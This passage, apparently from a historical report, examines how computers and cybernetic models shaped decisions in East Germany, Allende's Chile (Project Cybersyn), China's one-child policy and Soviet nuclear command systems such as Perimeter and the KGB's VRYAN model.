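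In April 1969, Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, told the Central Committee that cybernetics and operations research, the mathematical study of how to organize complex activities, were indisputably important for leadership. But he denied that they could supply the theoretical basis for leading society, because the aspects of society they examined were important but "not socially decisive". According to the CIA report, this was the only passage that drew applause in a speech 44 pages long in translation. An article in Neuer Weg (1969) repeated Hager's warning against treating society as a cybernetic system apart from its class conditions.

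Hager went further in *Einheit* in November 1971, after Ulbricht's fall. He wrote that Marxism-Leninism was the only science that could guide the management of all social processes. He argued that describing socialist society as a cybernetic system undermined its class content, and that a party that adopted this language would eventually stop being Marxist-Leninist.

Hager's argument depended on the party's claim that it had the right to rule because it led the working class in a struggle that Marxism-Leninism explained. Cybernetics described capitalist and socialist economies with the same diagrams, which did not include social classes. If those diagrams were enough to run a country, an engineer could do it as well as a party secretary. Hager left this last step mostly unstated, but the CIA analyst made it explicit, observing that the new thinking implicitly denied the theory of history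 that justified party rule.

Hager's argument does not fully support his conclusion. Someone outside a control loop has to set its target, so party leaders could have kept the right to set goals and let the system handle corrections. Ulbricht seems to have wanted something like this. But self-regulation would have greatly reduced the role of the thousands of lower officials who earned their positions by making those corrections, such as pressing a factory to meet its quota or choosing its director.

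### Why the party abandoned it

Hager's argument is unlikely to have been the main cause, given the order of events. Baker reports that the party replaced the New Economic System in 1968 with a modified version, the Economic System of Socialism, and dropped that in December 1970. Erich Honecker took over from Ulbricht in May 1971, and Hager's fullest attack came six months later. His 1969 warning may have weakened the reformers, but by 1971 he was explaining a decision the party had already made.

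The retreat was partly economic. The 1968 version left much of industry decentralized but restored central control over machine tools, chemicals, microelectronics and a few other fields. Ulbricht and Günter Mittag, the Central Committee's economic secretary, wanted to concentrate labour and investment there so that East Germany could overtake the West in selected industries, and they expected the benefits to spread to everyone else. To get quick results, leaders took decisions back from managers in these industries while still praising self-regulation. Baker also attributes the 1968 change partly to officials who feared that decentralization was eroding the party's authority, so the economic and political motives are hard to separate.

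Factional conflict had begun much earlier. The CIA report describes a conservative counterattack led by Honecker in December 1964, a year and a half after the reform became public. Baker sees a conflict between generations, in which young specialists stood to take over the daily running of industry from older party officials. The CIA report follows one official who had risen by 1967 to head a division for scientific management in the office of the Council of Ministers. In March 1968 he wrote a report on how the council worked, intended only for the prime minister. The prime minister was away, so it went to the Central Committee, where an opponent saw it. His own division then decided that he should leave because of his political attitude, and he resigned at the end of the year. Some of the specialists' proposals appear to have concerned the Central Committee staff's right to make appointments,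 a main source of its power.

The invasion of Czechoslovakia gave the conservatives their opportunity. Czechoslovak reformers had also drawn on cybernetics, and after the invasion any scheme that moved decisions away from the centre looked disloyal to Moscow. Segal connects the invasion with renewed attacks on the East German cyberneticians. In April 1969 the party newspaper denounced Heinz Liebscher, one of Klaus's closest collaborators, and the editor of the magazine that had published him lost his job. Pressure from Moscow and rivalry within the party explain the timing better than the philosophical dispute does, but the dispute was more than a pretext. The Central Committee's alarm makes it unlikely that cybernetics was mere window dressing, as the Czech commentator Jaroslav Krejčí later suggested it had been.

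The repudiation was also narrower than it sounded. Segal quotes Honecker telling the 1971 congress that cybernetics and systems research had finally been proved to be "pseudosciences". Yet Hager still accepted them as applied mathematics for managing the economy, Klaus kept publishing, and economists held a conference on cybernetics in 1985. Honecker's government also invested heavily in microelectronics from the late 1970s, and in 1987 he told Western reporters that this technology allowed the country to continue its "tried and trusted course". The party thus rejected a theory that redistributed decisions, but it kept buying and building computers that did not change who made decisions.

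### Cybersyn, part by part

By the end of 1971, Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of Chile's most important industries. The State Development Corporation was leading the nationalization. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer there, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer to ask for help applying cybernetics to the nationalized firms (Medina 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

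Beer had modelled a well-run organization on the human nervous system, in which local parts handle most problems themselves and pass on only those they cannot solve. When he explained this to Allende in November, the president insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top level of the model, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." The story comes from Beer, though his interpreter confirmed it to Medina. It shows that the project was ambiguous from the start, since putting the people in charge meant in practice putting Allende in charge.

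The project, later named Cybersyn, had four parts. The most useful was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines. The national computer centre could spare only one of its four mainframes, so Beer's team used the telex network to send figures from factories to that machine. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from the book, describes it as the team's great stroke of luck that they found 400 telex machines the previous government had bought and left in storage.

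The second part, Cyberstride, was software that filtered the figures. It used Bayesian forecasting, a method for updating the probability of each possible explanation as new data arrive, to distinguish a passing fluctuation from a lasting change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cement works usually makes 100 tonnes a day and one day reports 80. The software starts with a 10 percent chance that output has fallen for good and a 90 percent chance of a one-day accident. Another low figure would follow a lasting fall 60 percent of the time but an accident only 5 percent of the time. If one arrives, the chance of a lasting fall becomes

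(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 57 percent.

A third low figure raises it to 94 percent. Officials could therefore ignore most of the daily figures and focus on the few factories that seemed to be in real trouble.

This worked only if the figures arrived quickly. *Project Cybersyn* (Shalizi, 2022), a statistician's assessment of Medina's book and its technical sources, concludes that they did not. Collecting the measurements, running them through the mainframe and returning the results took too long for Cyberstride to work as an early warning system. Busy managers then had little reason to send their data promptly, which made the warnings worse. Setup was also slow, because engineers had to visit each plant to choose what to measure and decide which values were normal.

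An economic simulator called CHECO was supposed to let ministers test policies before adopting them. The team built some models, but Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted them. The last part, the operations room, became famous for its fibreglass chairs with buttons in the armrests. The buttons controlled slide projectors hidden behind the walls, and graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand. Allende visited the prototype on 30 December 1972 but never formally opened it.

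None of these parts made decisions. Cyberstride could signal a problem at a factory, but managers and officials had to identify it and decide how to respond. It also did not draw up plans or set prices, as Kantorovich's method would have. In this report's terms, Cybersyn was decision support, and most of it was unfinished.

### The truck owners' strike of October 1972

Much of Cybersyn's reputation comes from October 1972, when some 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against the government, and some blocked roads. Other business associations supported them, and the United States provided substantial funds. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for matters such as transport, energy and food supply. Telex machines, many of them already installed by the Cybersyn team, linked the centres. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials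 used it to learn which roads were open, locate the trucks they still controlled and direct fuel and raw materials to where they were most needed.

Admirers credit the whole Cybersyn system with keeping goods moving during the strike. Baker, for instance, writes that it succeeded and calls it a flexible way to handle unexpected events. Shalizi credits only the telex network, because the officials who coordinated the trucks apparently made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. Telex machines were better than telephones mainly because they left a written record, and telegrams would have served as well. The strike ended on 2 November after a political compromise in which Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet. In Shalizi's view, the network gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position.

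Medina's evidence supports the narrower reading. The people she interviewed, inside and outside the project, agreed that the network had helped the government survive, but they were talking about messages between people, and no computer analysis was involved. Beer's ideas may deserve some credit, because Flores's linked command centres resembled the organization Beer recommended, but a government can link its offices without a theory of cybernetics.

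A second truck owners' strike in August 1973 showed the limits of the network. The government again used it to find trucks, supplies and open roads, but better information could not protect drivers from attack. By mid-August, 20 people had died. Flores had concluded after the first strike that Cybersyn could not cope with inflation, a shortage of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. Beer disagreed and proposed extending cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption.

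### Fears of central control, and the coup

The project became public in January 1973, when the British newspaper the *Observer* reported that a secret computer system was controlling the entire Chilean economy. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* wrote that the governing coalition "controls us by computer". Medina calls the *Observer*'s portrayal damaging and untrue, and the technology could not do what these headlines described. Beer answered such fears by describing his inventions as the people's tools. He wanted workers to control the system and to build the models of their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than they did.

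In practice, engineers built the models and managers supplied the data, and ordinary workers had little part in either. Beer's design gave each factory a chance to fix a problem before anyone above it was told. But Shalizi, citing Medina, reports that the staff sent warnings to the factory, the central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. The factory's independence therefore depended on officials in Santiago choosing not to act on what they already knew. An elected government might show that restraint, but nothing in the system required its successor to do the same.

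Central access would also have given managers a reason to falsify their figures, as Soviet managers did. Shalizi notes that Medina does not discuss this incentive, and suggests it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. The system might have received fairly honest data partly because so little depended on it.

The armed forces seized power on 11 September 1973, and Allende died. Days earlier, he had asked for the operations room to be moved to the palace, perhaps to be nearer the centre of the telex network. The military stopped work on Cybersyn. One soldier stabbed the designers' slides with a knife, while other officers summoned team members and computer experts who had never worked on the system to question them about it. The officers soon lost interest, and they abandoned or destroyed what remained.

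The new rulers did not use Cybersyn, which Allende's opponents had called an instrument of political control. It recorded factory output, from which a military government could have learned little about its enemies. It was also of little economic use to them, since by 1975 they had adopted a programme to privatize most of the nationalized firms and lay off 80,000 government employees, and there would soon be far fewer state factories to monitor.

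## China in 1980: computer projections and the one-child policy

On 25 September 1980 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter urging party and Youth League members to have only one child. China had already limited births for a decade, but no country had ever asked this of nearly all its couples. The government could cite computer projections from a missile-design laboratory to support the policy.

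According to one influential account, the projections were the reason for the policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that between 1978 and 1980 the missile scientist Song Jian redefined China's population problem, devised a one-child solution and persuaded the leadership that it was "the only way out". The publisher's description of her book *Just One Child* says more bluntly that a few aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking. Other scholars believe that the leaders had decided before they saw Song's figures.

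### From missile guidance to birth control

Song had studied cybernetics in Moscow and worked on missile guidance in the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, whose protection mattered during the Cultural Revolution. Greenhalgh says in *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2010) that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished under Mao", while most defence scientists could continue working. So when Mao's successors wanted expert advice on population, China had few demographers to give it.

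Song came across the idea of controlling population mathematically on a trip to Europe in 1978. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* suggests that one inspiration may have been a paper the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder co-wrote in the early 1970s. The paper was about finding the birth rate that would "steer" a population to a chosen age profile as quickly as possible. A missile engineer solves a similar problem by comparing the missile's course with its target and calculating how to move the fins. In the population version, the number of people at each age replaces the missile's position, and the birth rate replaces the fins. But a controller can move fins by sending a signal, while a government has to persuade or force couples to change how many children they have.

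Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer who opposed the policy from the start, offers the most detailed challenge to Greenhalgh's account. In *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009), a history of how the policy arose, he recalls that Song gave a stack of papers from the trip to his colleague Li Guangyuan, who collected data from the statistics bureau and the police ministry. In November 1978 the organizer of a national population conference let Li listen but not take part, because he saw little reason for engineers to attend.

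Li had much more success at the next conference, in Chengdu in December 1979. He told the delegates that once he had entered the population data, his computer could print a forecast for the next hundred years in less than an hour. Liang, who was in the audience, remembers that Li won over everyone, including a senior official of the government's birth planning group. Researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University were also using computers to forecast population, but they made much less of an impression. Liang attributes this partly to their less lively speaker and partly to the political standing and Beijing location of the missile ministry, where Song's group worked.

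### How the projection worked

A population projection begins with the number of people of each age. For each following year, the computer uses death rates to calculate how many people survive to be a year older, then adds the babies born to women of each age. The main assumption is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates.

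Song's paper *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* gives 2.17 as China's critical fertility rate. Above this rate the population eventually grows without limit, and below it the population eventually shrinks. The rate is higher than 2 because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

China had about a billion people in 1980. Song's group calculated that if women kept having three children each, the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 and reach 4.26 billion by 2080. It estimated that the ideal population in a century's time would be 650 to 700 million. To reach that target, China would have to reduce fertility to one child per woman by 1985, keep it there for 20 to 40 years and then slowly let it rise to the replacement level.

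A much simpler model than Song's shows how far the result depends on assumed fertility. Suppose that everyone has children at 25 and dies at 75, and that 500 million of China's people in 1980 are under 25. Each generation is then *r* times as large as the one before, where *r* is the fertility rate divided by 2.17. The people alive in 2080 belong to the second, third and fourth generations born after those 500 million, so the population in 2080 is

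500 million × (*r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴).

| Children per woman | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.1 billion |
| 2.75 | 3.1 billion |
| 2.28 | 1.7 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.2 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.5 billion |

At three children per woman, the result is close to Song's 4.26 billion, so his arithmetic was sound, but fertility was already below three. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) puts fertility at 2.7 to 2.8 at the end of the 1970s, down from nearly 6 around 1970. The Chinese demographer Ma Yingtong gives 2.28 for 1980. In the simple model, using 2.75 instead of 2.28 adds 1.4 billion people by 2080.

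The choice of an ideal population mattered just as much. If each woman has one child for a single generation and fertility then returns to 2.17, the simple model levels off at about 690 million people, which is within Song's ideal range. With two children per woman for that generation, it levels off at about 1.4 billion. Anyone who accepted 700 million as the target had therefore largely accepted the one-child policy, whatever the computer calculated afterwards. According to Whyte and his co-authors, Song's group drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that predicted disaster if growth continued, and on similar Western writings that critics have since largely discredited.

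Few leaders could have followed Song's differential equations, so the system was opaque to them. But they did not need to understand the equations to ask why fertility would stay at three children per woman after halving in ten years, or who had decided that 700 million people was enough.

### The two-child proposals

Researchers outside Song's group also offered advice. In March 1979 Liu Zheng and two colleagues at Renmin University in Beijing had recommended that the government ban third children and encourage couples to stop at one, but they did not oppose second children. Liang, then a researcher at a provincial party school, wanted to let every couple have two children if they married and had children later. According to China Daily (2013), he argued that this would still keep the population under 1.2 billion, the official target for the end of the century.

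Later births help because they move some children beyond the target date. Suppose 20 million babies are born each year and couples gradually postpone having children until, by 2000, they have them four years later than before. About four years' worth of births, or 80 million, would then happen after 2000 instead of before it, even if no couple has fewer children.

Liang's plan could therefore meet the target for 2000, but not Song's target for 2080. It also conflicted with what officials were already saying. On 2 February 1980 Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning, said that China could stay near 1.2 billion only if 95 percent of urban couples and 90 percent of rural ones had a single child. Later calculations contradicted her. Liang reports that many researchers, including Song, used the 1982 census to project that a one-child policy would result in a population of only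 1.06 billion by 2000. According to Liang, the 1.2 billion target left room for every peasant couple to have two children.

The party leadership considered relaxing the policy in 1981 because of conflict in the villages. One option was to allow all rural couples a second child. That December most provincial party secretaries asked for strict control, and none spoke in favour of relaxation. The birth planning authorities were also opposed, and the leadership dropped the idea. Kantorovich's computed prices had threatened the authority of Soviet planners, but Song's projections did not threaten any official's authority. They affected decisions that belonged to families, and enforcing the policy gave officials more power over those families.

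In 1984 Liang persuaded leaders in Beijing to try his plan in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province (Marketplace, 2010). This trial and similar ones in other rural counties eventually covered about eight million people. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) finds that the trials were popular and had good demographic results, but the government did not adopt a two-child rule nationally until 2015.

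*Too early or too late* (Qin and Wang 2017) compared Yicheng's birth rate with that of a "synthetic" county, a weighted combination of other Shanxi counties chosen to resemble it. In a summary for N-IUSSP, Qin and Wang concluded that moving to a two-child rule would have very little effect on fertility, and perhaps none in rural areas like Yicheng. The result supports Liang's claim that allowing two children need not cause a baby boom. It is weaker evidence about 1980, because fertility had fallen further by the time the trial began and many rural couples elsewhere could soon have a second child if their first was a girl.

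### Did the computer decide?

A computer's output determines a policy if a different output would have led to a different policy. If the leaders would have chosen the same policy anyway and use the output to persuade others, the output is only a justification. These cases are easy to confuse because in both, the policy matches the calculation and the leaders cite it.

Most of the dates suggest that officials used the projections to justify a policy they were already moving towards. In February 1978 the premier, Hua Guofeng, promised to cut annual population growth to below 1 percent within three years. That October the party endorsed the slogan "best one, at most two", and in January 1979 a national meeting called for economic penalties on couples who had a second child. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that several provinces began restricting couples to one child in late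 1979. The press first reported Song's projections in February 1980. Liang concludes from letters written that month that Chen Muhua had not known of Song's work before then.

The evidence from December 1979 is less clear. That month Chen announced that the second half of the slogan, "at most two", no longer applied. One of her deputies heard Li Guangyuan speak in Chengdu the same month, so news of the projections may have reached her earlier than Liang thinks. But the projections cannot explain the penalties proposed eleven months earlier.

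The official reasons for the policy also kept changing. Officials first said it was necessary to bring population growth below 1 percent by 1980. In August 1979 Chen said it was needed to reach zero growth by 2000, and from February 1980 the stated goal was to keep the population within 1.2 billion. If the government had derived the policy from a calculation, it would have had less need to find new targets for it. The government also kept the policy when the 1982 census data made the 1.2 billion target look much easier to reach. It relaxed the rules for some rural couples, but because of resistance in the countryside.

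Liang spent decades campaigning against the policy, so he is not a neutral historian. *中國人口政策的歷史分期* (2015), a study of the periods of Chinese population policy, warns that his work mixes value judgements with historical analysis, though it credits him with recognizing the importance of politics. But Whyte and his co-authors also date the leaders' interest in a one-child limit to 1978. They call Song's projections "a scientific-sounding justification" for the limit, but concede that the record of how the leaders reached their decision is still unclear.

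Part of Greenhalgh's argument holds despite this criticism. She writes that "scientific decision-making" broke a political logjam, and some leaders were still unconvinced in early 1980. At a secret meeting that April, Song persuaded many policymakers to support a one-child limit for nearly everyone, but Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang, two of the most senior leaders, doubted that it was feasible. A commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) attributes the use of an open letter instead of a law to such doubts. The projections may therefore have made the policy stricter and more uniform, even if they did not give the leaders the idea.

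Minutes of the April meeting could help settle the matter if they showed whether anyone changed position after seeing the figures. Drafts of the policy from before February 1980 could also help. Greenhalgh would be right about the policy's severity if those drafts allowed most rural couples a second child, but if they already limited nearly everyone to one, Song supplied only the argument for it.

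Song gained influence either way. He became head of the State Science and Technology Commission in 1985 and in 1986 a state councillor, a rank equal to vice-premier. According to the Jamaica Gleaner commentary, he persuaded the new party leader, Jiang Zemin, to tighten the one-child policy after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

### What happened to fertility

The policy's first years did not go as its supporters had planned. Fertility dropped in 1980, rose in 1981 and 1982, and fluctuated for most of the decade, despite 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions in 1983 alone. Fertility rebounded partly because officials had stopped insisting on late marriage, which had been part of the 1970s campaign and was central to Liang's plan. The average age at marriage fell by about two years after 1980.

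Fertility then fell well below replacement as incomes and education rose. China's population peaked at around 1.4 billion, according to Scientific American. The demographer Yi Fuxian, a prominent critic of the policy, estimates in the Taipei Times (2023) that it would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without official restrictions. Song's figure of 4.26 billion showed what would happen if fertility stayed at three children per woman, so it was not strictly a forecast. It was a poor baseline for judging a one-child policy, because fertility was much more likely to keep falling.

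Researchers sponsored by the birth planning commission made a similar mistake in the late 1990s when they tried to measure the policy's success. They extended the slow decline in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 in a straight line and concluded that birth planning had prevented 338 million births by 1998. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and credited it to the one-child policy, although much of the fall in fertility had come before 1980. The straight line implied 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. Whyte and his co-authors found that the average rate in 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970, but no compulsory limits, had fallen to 22.0 by that year.

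Such comparisons depend on which countries the researchers choose. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, argues that a later study with a more elaborate statistical method still relied on subjective choices, which led it to underestimate the effect of birth planning.

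## Soviet and Chinese military command

China's leaders had months to consider Song Jian's projections, but a Soviet leader warned of incoming American missiles would have had only minutes to respond. The Soviet Union built two systems with such an attack in mind. Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", would let the country retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A computer model at the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, estimated when the United States might become strong enough to attack. China's armed forces now want AI to help commanders decide faster, but they answer to the Communist Party, which has always limited what commanders may decide.

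### The weak point in Soviet nuclear command

In the early 1980s, no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorize a nuclear launch, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret American review that the US government released in part in 2015. They would usually have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order, possibly while moving to a bunker. They were also old and ill, and three general secretaries, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died between November 1982 and March 1985. If the leaders failed to act, the board wrote, the strategic arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless".

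*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis (Hines 1995), collects interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. One of them, the missile tester A. S. Kalashnikov, had calculated that after an all-out American strike only 2 percent of surviving silos would be able to launch. Research institutes of the missile industry and the Strategic Rocket Forces estimated 6 and 10 percent. Kalashnikov blamed communications above all; a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

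Giving generals standing authority to launch would have made retaliation more certain, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, may have been hinting at this in articles he published in those years. But the generals would have held that authority in peacetime too, an extreme case of the guardianship dilemma. Andrian Danilevich, a general who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, told Hines that the Soviet military first made sure nobody could launch a weapon without permission, and only then asked how to guarantee a launch. Perimeter could serve both aims because it would hand over launch authority only after an attack had apparently destroyed the leadership.

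### How Perimeter worked

Most public descriptions of Perimeter rely on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces. Thompson (2009) interviewed him for the magazine *Wired*, and Imbrie and Buchanan, in *Hitting the Books*, give a similar account. They describe the following steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant, according to the part of Thompson's article quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).
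2. Sensors check for the ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet soil would cause.
3. If the sensors indicate an attack, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If the links work, it takes no further action, since someone with authority is presumably still alive.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
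5. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off and radio launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

The command rockets replaced the cables and radio stations that an attack would have destroyed. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Central Committee on strategic arms, told Hines that each rocket would transmit to its own group of missile silos. Planners assumed that the missiles in those silos would by then be aimed at economic targets instead of American missiles. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been in charge of the Rocket Forces' control systems, said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

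Requiring two signs of an attack makes a false alarm less likely, but the benefit is smaller if the same event can produce both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly reporting an explosion, and the links to Moscow have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the faults are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But an earthquake can shake the sensors and cut the cables. If the links fail in half of the cases in which the sensors are wrong, the chance of both rises to 1 in 200. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis. This shortens the time in which an accident could happen, but the people in the bunker would also be most inclined to believe a false alarm during a crisis.

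### Conflicting testimony about the last step

The witnesses agree that the Soviet Union developed command rockets, but disagree about whether a human being had to order their launch.

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that the system would fire automatically, without anyone pushing a button. Six months later Kataev described two ways to launch the command rockets. The leadership could order the launch directly, or it could release a lock before an attack. Sensors beside each rocket would then fire it, with no further human decision, when they detected light, shock, radiation or pressure from a nuclear strike. He said the rockets were operational by the early 1980s.

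Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted them both in September 1993. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his statement that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. According to Surikov, the head of his institute approved the design, as did Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it was never built. Korobushin himself had told Hines that the automatic system existed.

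Danilevich's answers were less consistent. He first described a rocket that would launch after seismic sensors registered a massive strike. When Hines pressed him on fully automatic retaliation, he said the idea existed but the military had dropped it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. Yarynich also told Thompson that the high command had rejected several designs for launching without human involvement. He stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, meaning they did not have to.

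The evidence favours a system with a human crew. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and Yarynich and Danilevich support him on the main point. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich visited Perimeter's spherical concrete bunkers in the early 1980s and that a handful of officers served there. The dates are also compatible if the command rockets were ready in the early 1980s and Akhromeyev turned down the automatic trigger a few years later. Imbrie and Buchanan date the deployment of the system with a bunker crew to within two years of late 1983. Korobushin's statement is harder to explain, because he knew the control systems well. He may have meant only that the missile crews themselves would have nothing to do, or he may have wanted an American visitor to believe that retaliation was certain.

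If Surikov was right, Akhromeyev's refusal of the automatic trigger was unusual, because Soviet arms designers generally got what they wanted. Kataev recalled that a factory director once asked the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, to take a few dozen missiles the army did not need, because he had no other way to feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles. The ministries that resisted OGAS had been protecting their own power, but Akhromeyev had less to protect, since the trigger would have replaced his judgement only after he was presumably dead. This makes Danilevich's explanation, that the refusal came from fear of an accident, more convincing than it would be if Akhromeyev's job had been at stake.

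### Could the officers in the bunker refuse?

Thompson doubted that the crew made much difference, because an officer in the bunker would be alone or nearly alone, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country, and trained to follow a checklist.

The best evidence that an officer might refuse to rely on a computer comes from the autumn of 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre. Imbrie and Buchanan recount that the computer reported one missile, then two more, then another two, with the highest level of confidence. Petrov checked with other stations and put the chance of a real attack at 50 percent. Protocol required him to rely on the computer, but he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov believed that most of his colleagues would have reported an attack, because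 they had learned to obey orders and he was the only one with a civilian education.

An officer in Perimeter's bunker would have had the formal power to override the system, but less information than Petrov had and little way to find out whether he should use that power. The system would have given him authority only when the links to the General Staff had failed, so he could not easily have asked Moscow whether the sensors were right.

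### A system that let leaders wait

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran (named as Zheleznyakov in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*) claimed that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a warning of attack may launch at once because he fears he will soon be unable to. If he can switch on a system that will retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is true.

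A simple calculation shows how Perimeter could make a leader more willing to wait before launching. Suppose he thinks that failing to retaliate against a real attack would be three times as bad as launching because of a false alarm. Without Perimeter, he should launch if he puts the chance of a real attack above 25 percent. If Perimeter has a 90 percent chance of retaliating, the expected harm from waiting during a real attack falls by 90 percent, and he should launch only if he puts the chance above 77 percent. A leader who shared Petrov's estimate of 50 percent would launch without Perimeter but wait with it. If Perimeter had only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would be 40 percent, and he would launch.

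The secrecy around Perimeter is easier to explain if the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders than if it was meant to deter the Americans. Yarynich thought it was stupid to hide the system, because it could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. The Soviet military did not tell even its chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). A secret system could still restrain the few Soviet leaders who knew of it. But the Soviet military normally kept such things secret, so the secrecy is weak evidence of the designers' motives.

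Soviet nuclear command aimed for speed as well as restraint. Korobushin told Hines that his main goal was to launch as soon as satellites and radar had detected an attack, and that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Kataev said the leadership could also use the command rockets when there was too little time for the normal procedure. The same equipment could thus help a leader wait or launch faster.

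### The KGB's computer model

In the mid-1970s, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, after the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Unlike Perimeter, which would have responded to explosions that had already happened, VRYAN concerned a war that had not begun. The KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model.

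The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board worked out how the program operated, partly from the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who had defected to Britain. The program contained 40,000 weighted military, political and economic items, chosen based on what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. Gosplan, the planning committee that had declined to let computers set its own plans, sent classified figures on the state budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

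The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB reported the results to the Politburo monthly.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The program's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board also had a report that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks, but found no evidence that the Politburo had planned this.

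The score measured relative strength, but the KGB's analysts treated it as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. Economic stagnation alone could therefore look like a growing risk of nuclear war. For example, if the score depended only on total output, annual growth of 3 percent in the American economy and 1 percent in the Soviet economy would lower it from 60 to 45 in about 15 years and to 40 about six years later, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. These growth rates are invented, and the real program used much more than output, but any model used to infer intentions from strength has this flaw.

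Few people could have checked the program's results, because it was secret, too large to work through by hand, and run by the same agency that supplied much of its data. Nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made them more willing to trust a model that was supposed to turn the strategic balance into a number.

### Operation RYAN and the search for evidence

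In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered a worldwide search, now usually called Operation RYAN, for signs of a surprise attack. A special KGB institute had to send the first requirements to foreign stations by November. It asked for more time but didn't get it.

Some requirements were sensible, such as finding out about NATO's war plans. Others involved tracking movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, or watching banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

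The London station's political officers did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they supplied evidence for one anyway, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a top-priority cable "of strategic importance" about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives, so it singled out the station's report of a local blood donor campaign for praise.

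Each report added to the leaders' fears, and the leaders then asked for more. KGB officers would have sent such reports whether or not NATO was preparing for war, so the reports provided almost no evidence of NATO's intentions. Unlike Soviet factory managers, who had misled planners by hiding what they could produce, the officers could mislead their superiors with true facts selected to meet a quota.

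### How much the model affected Soviet judgement

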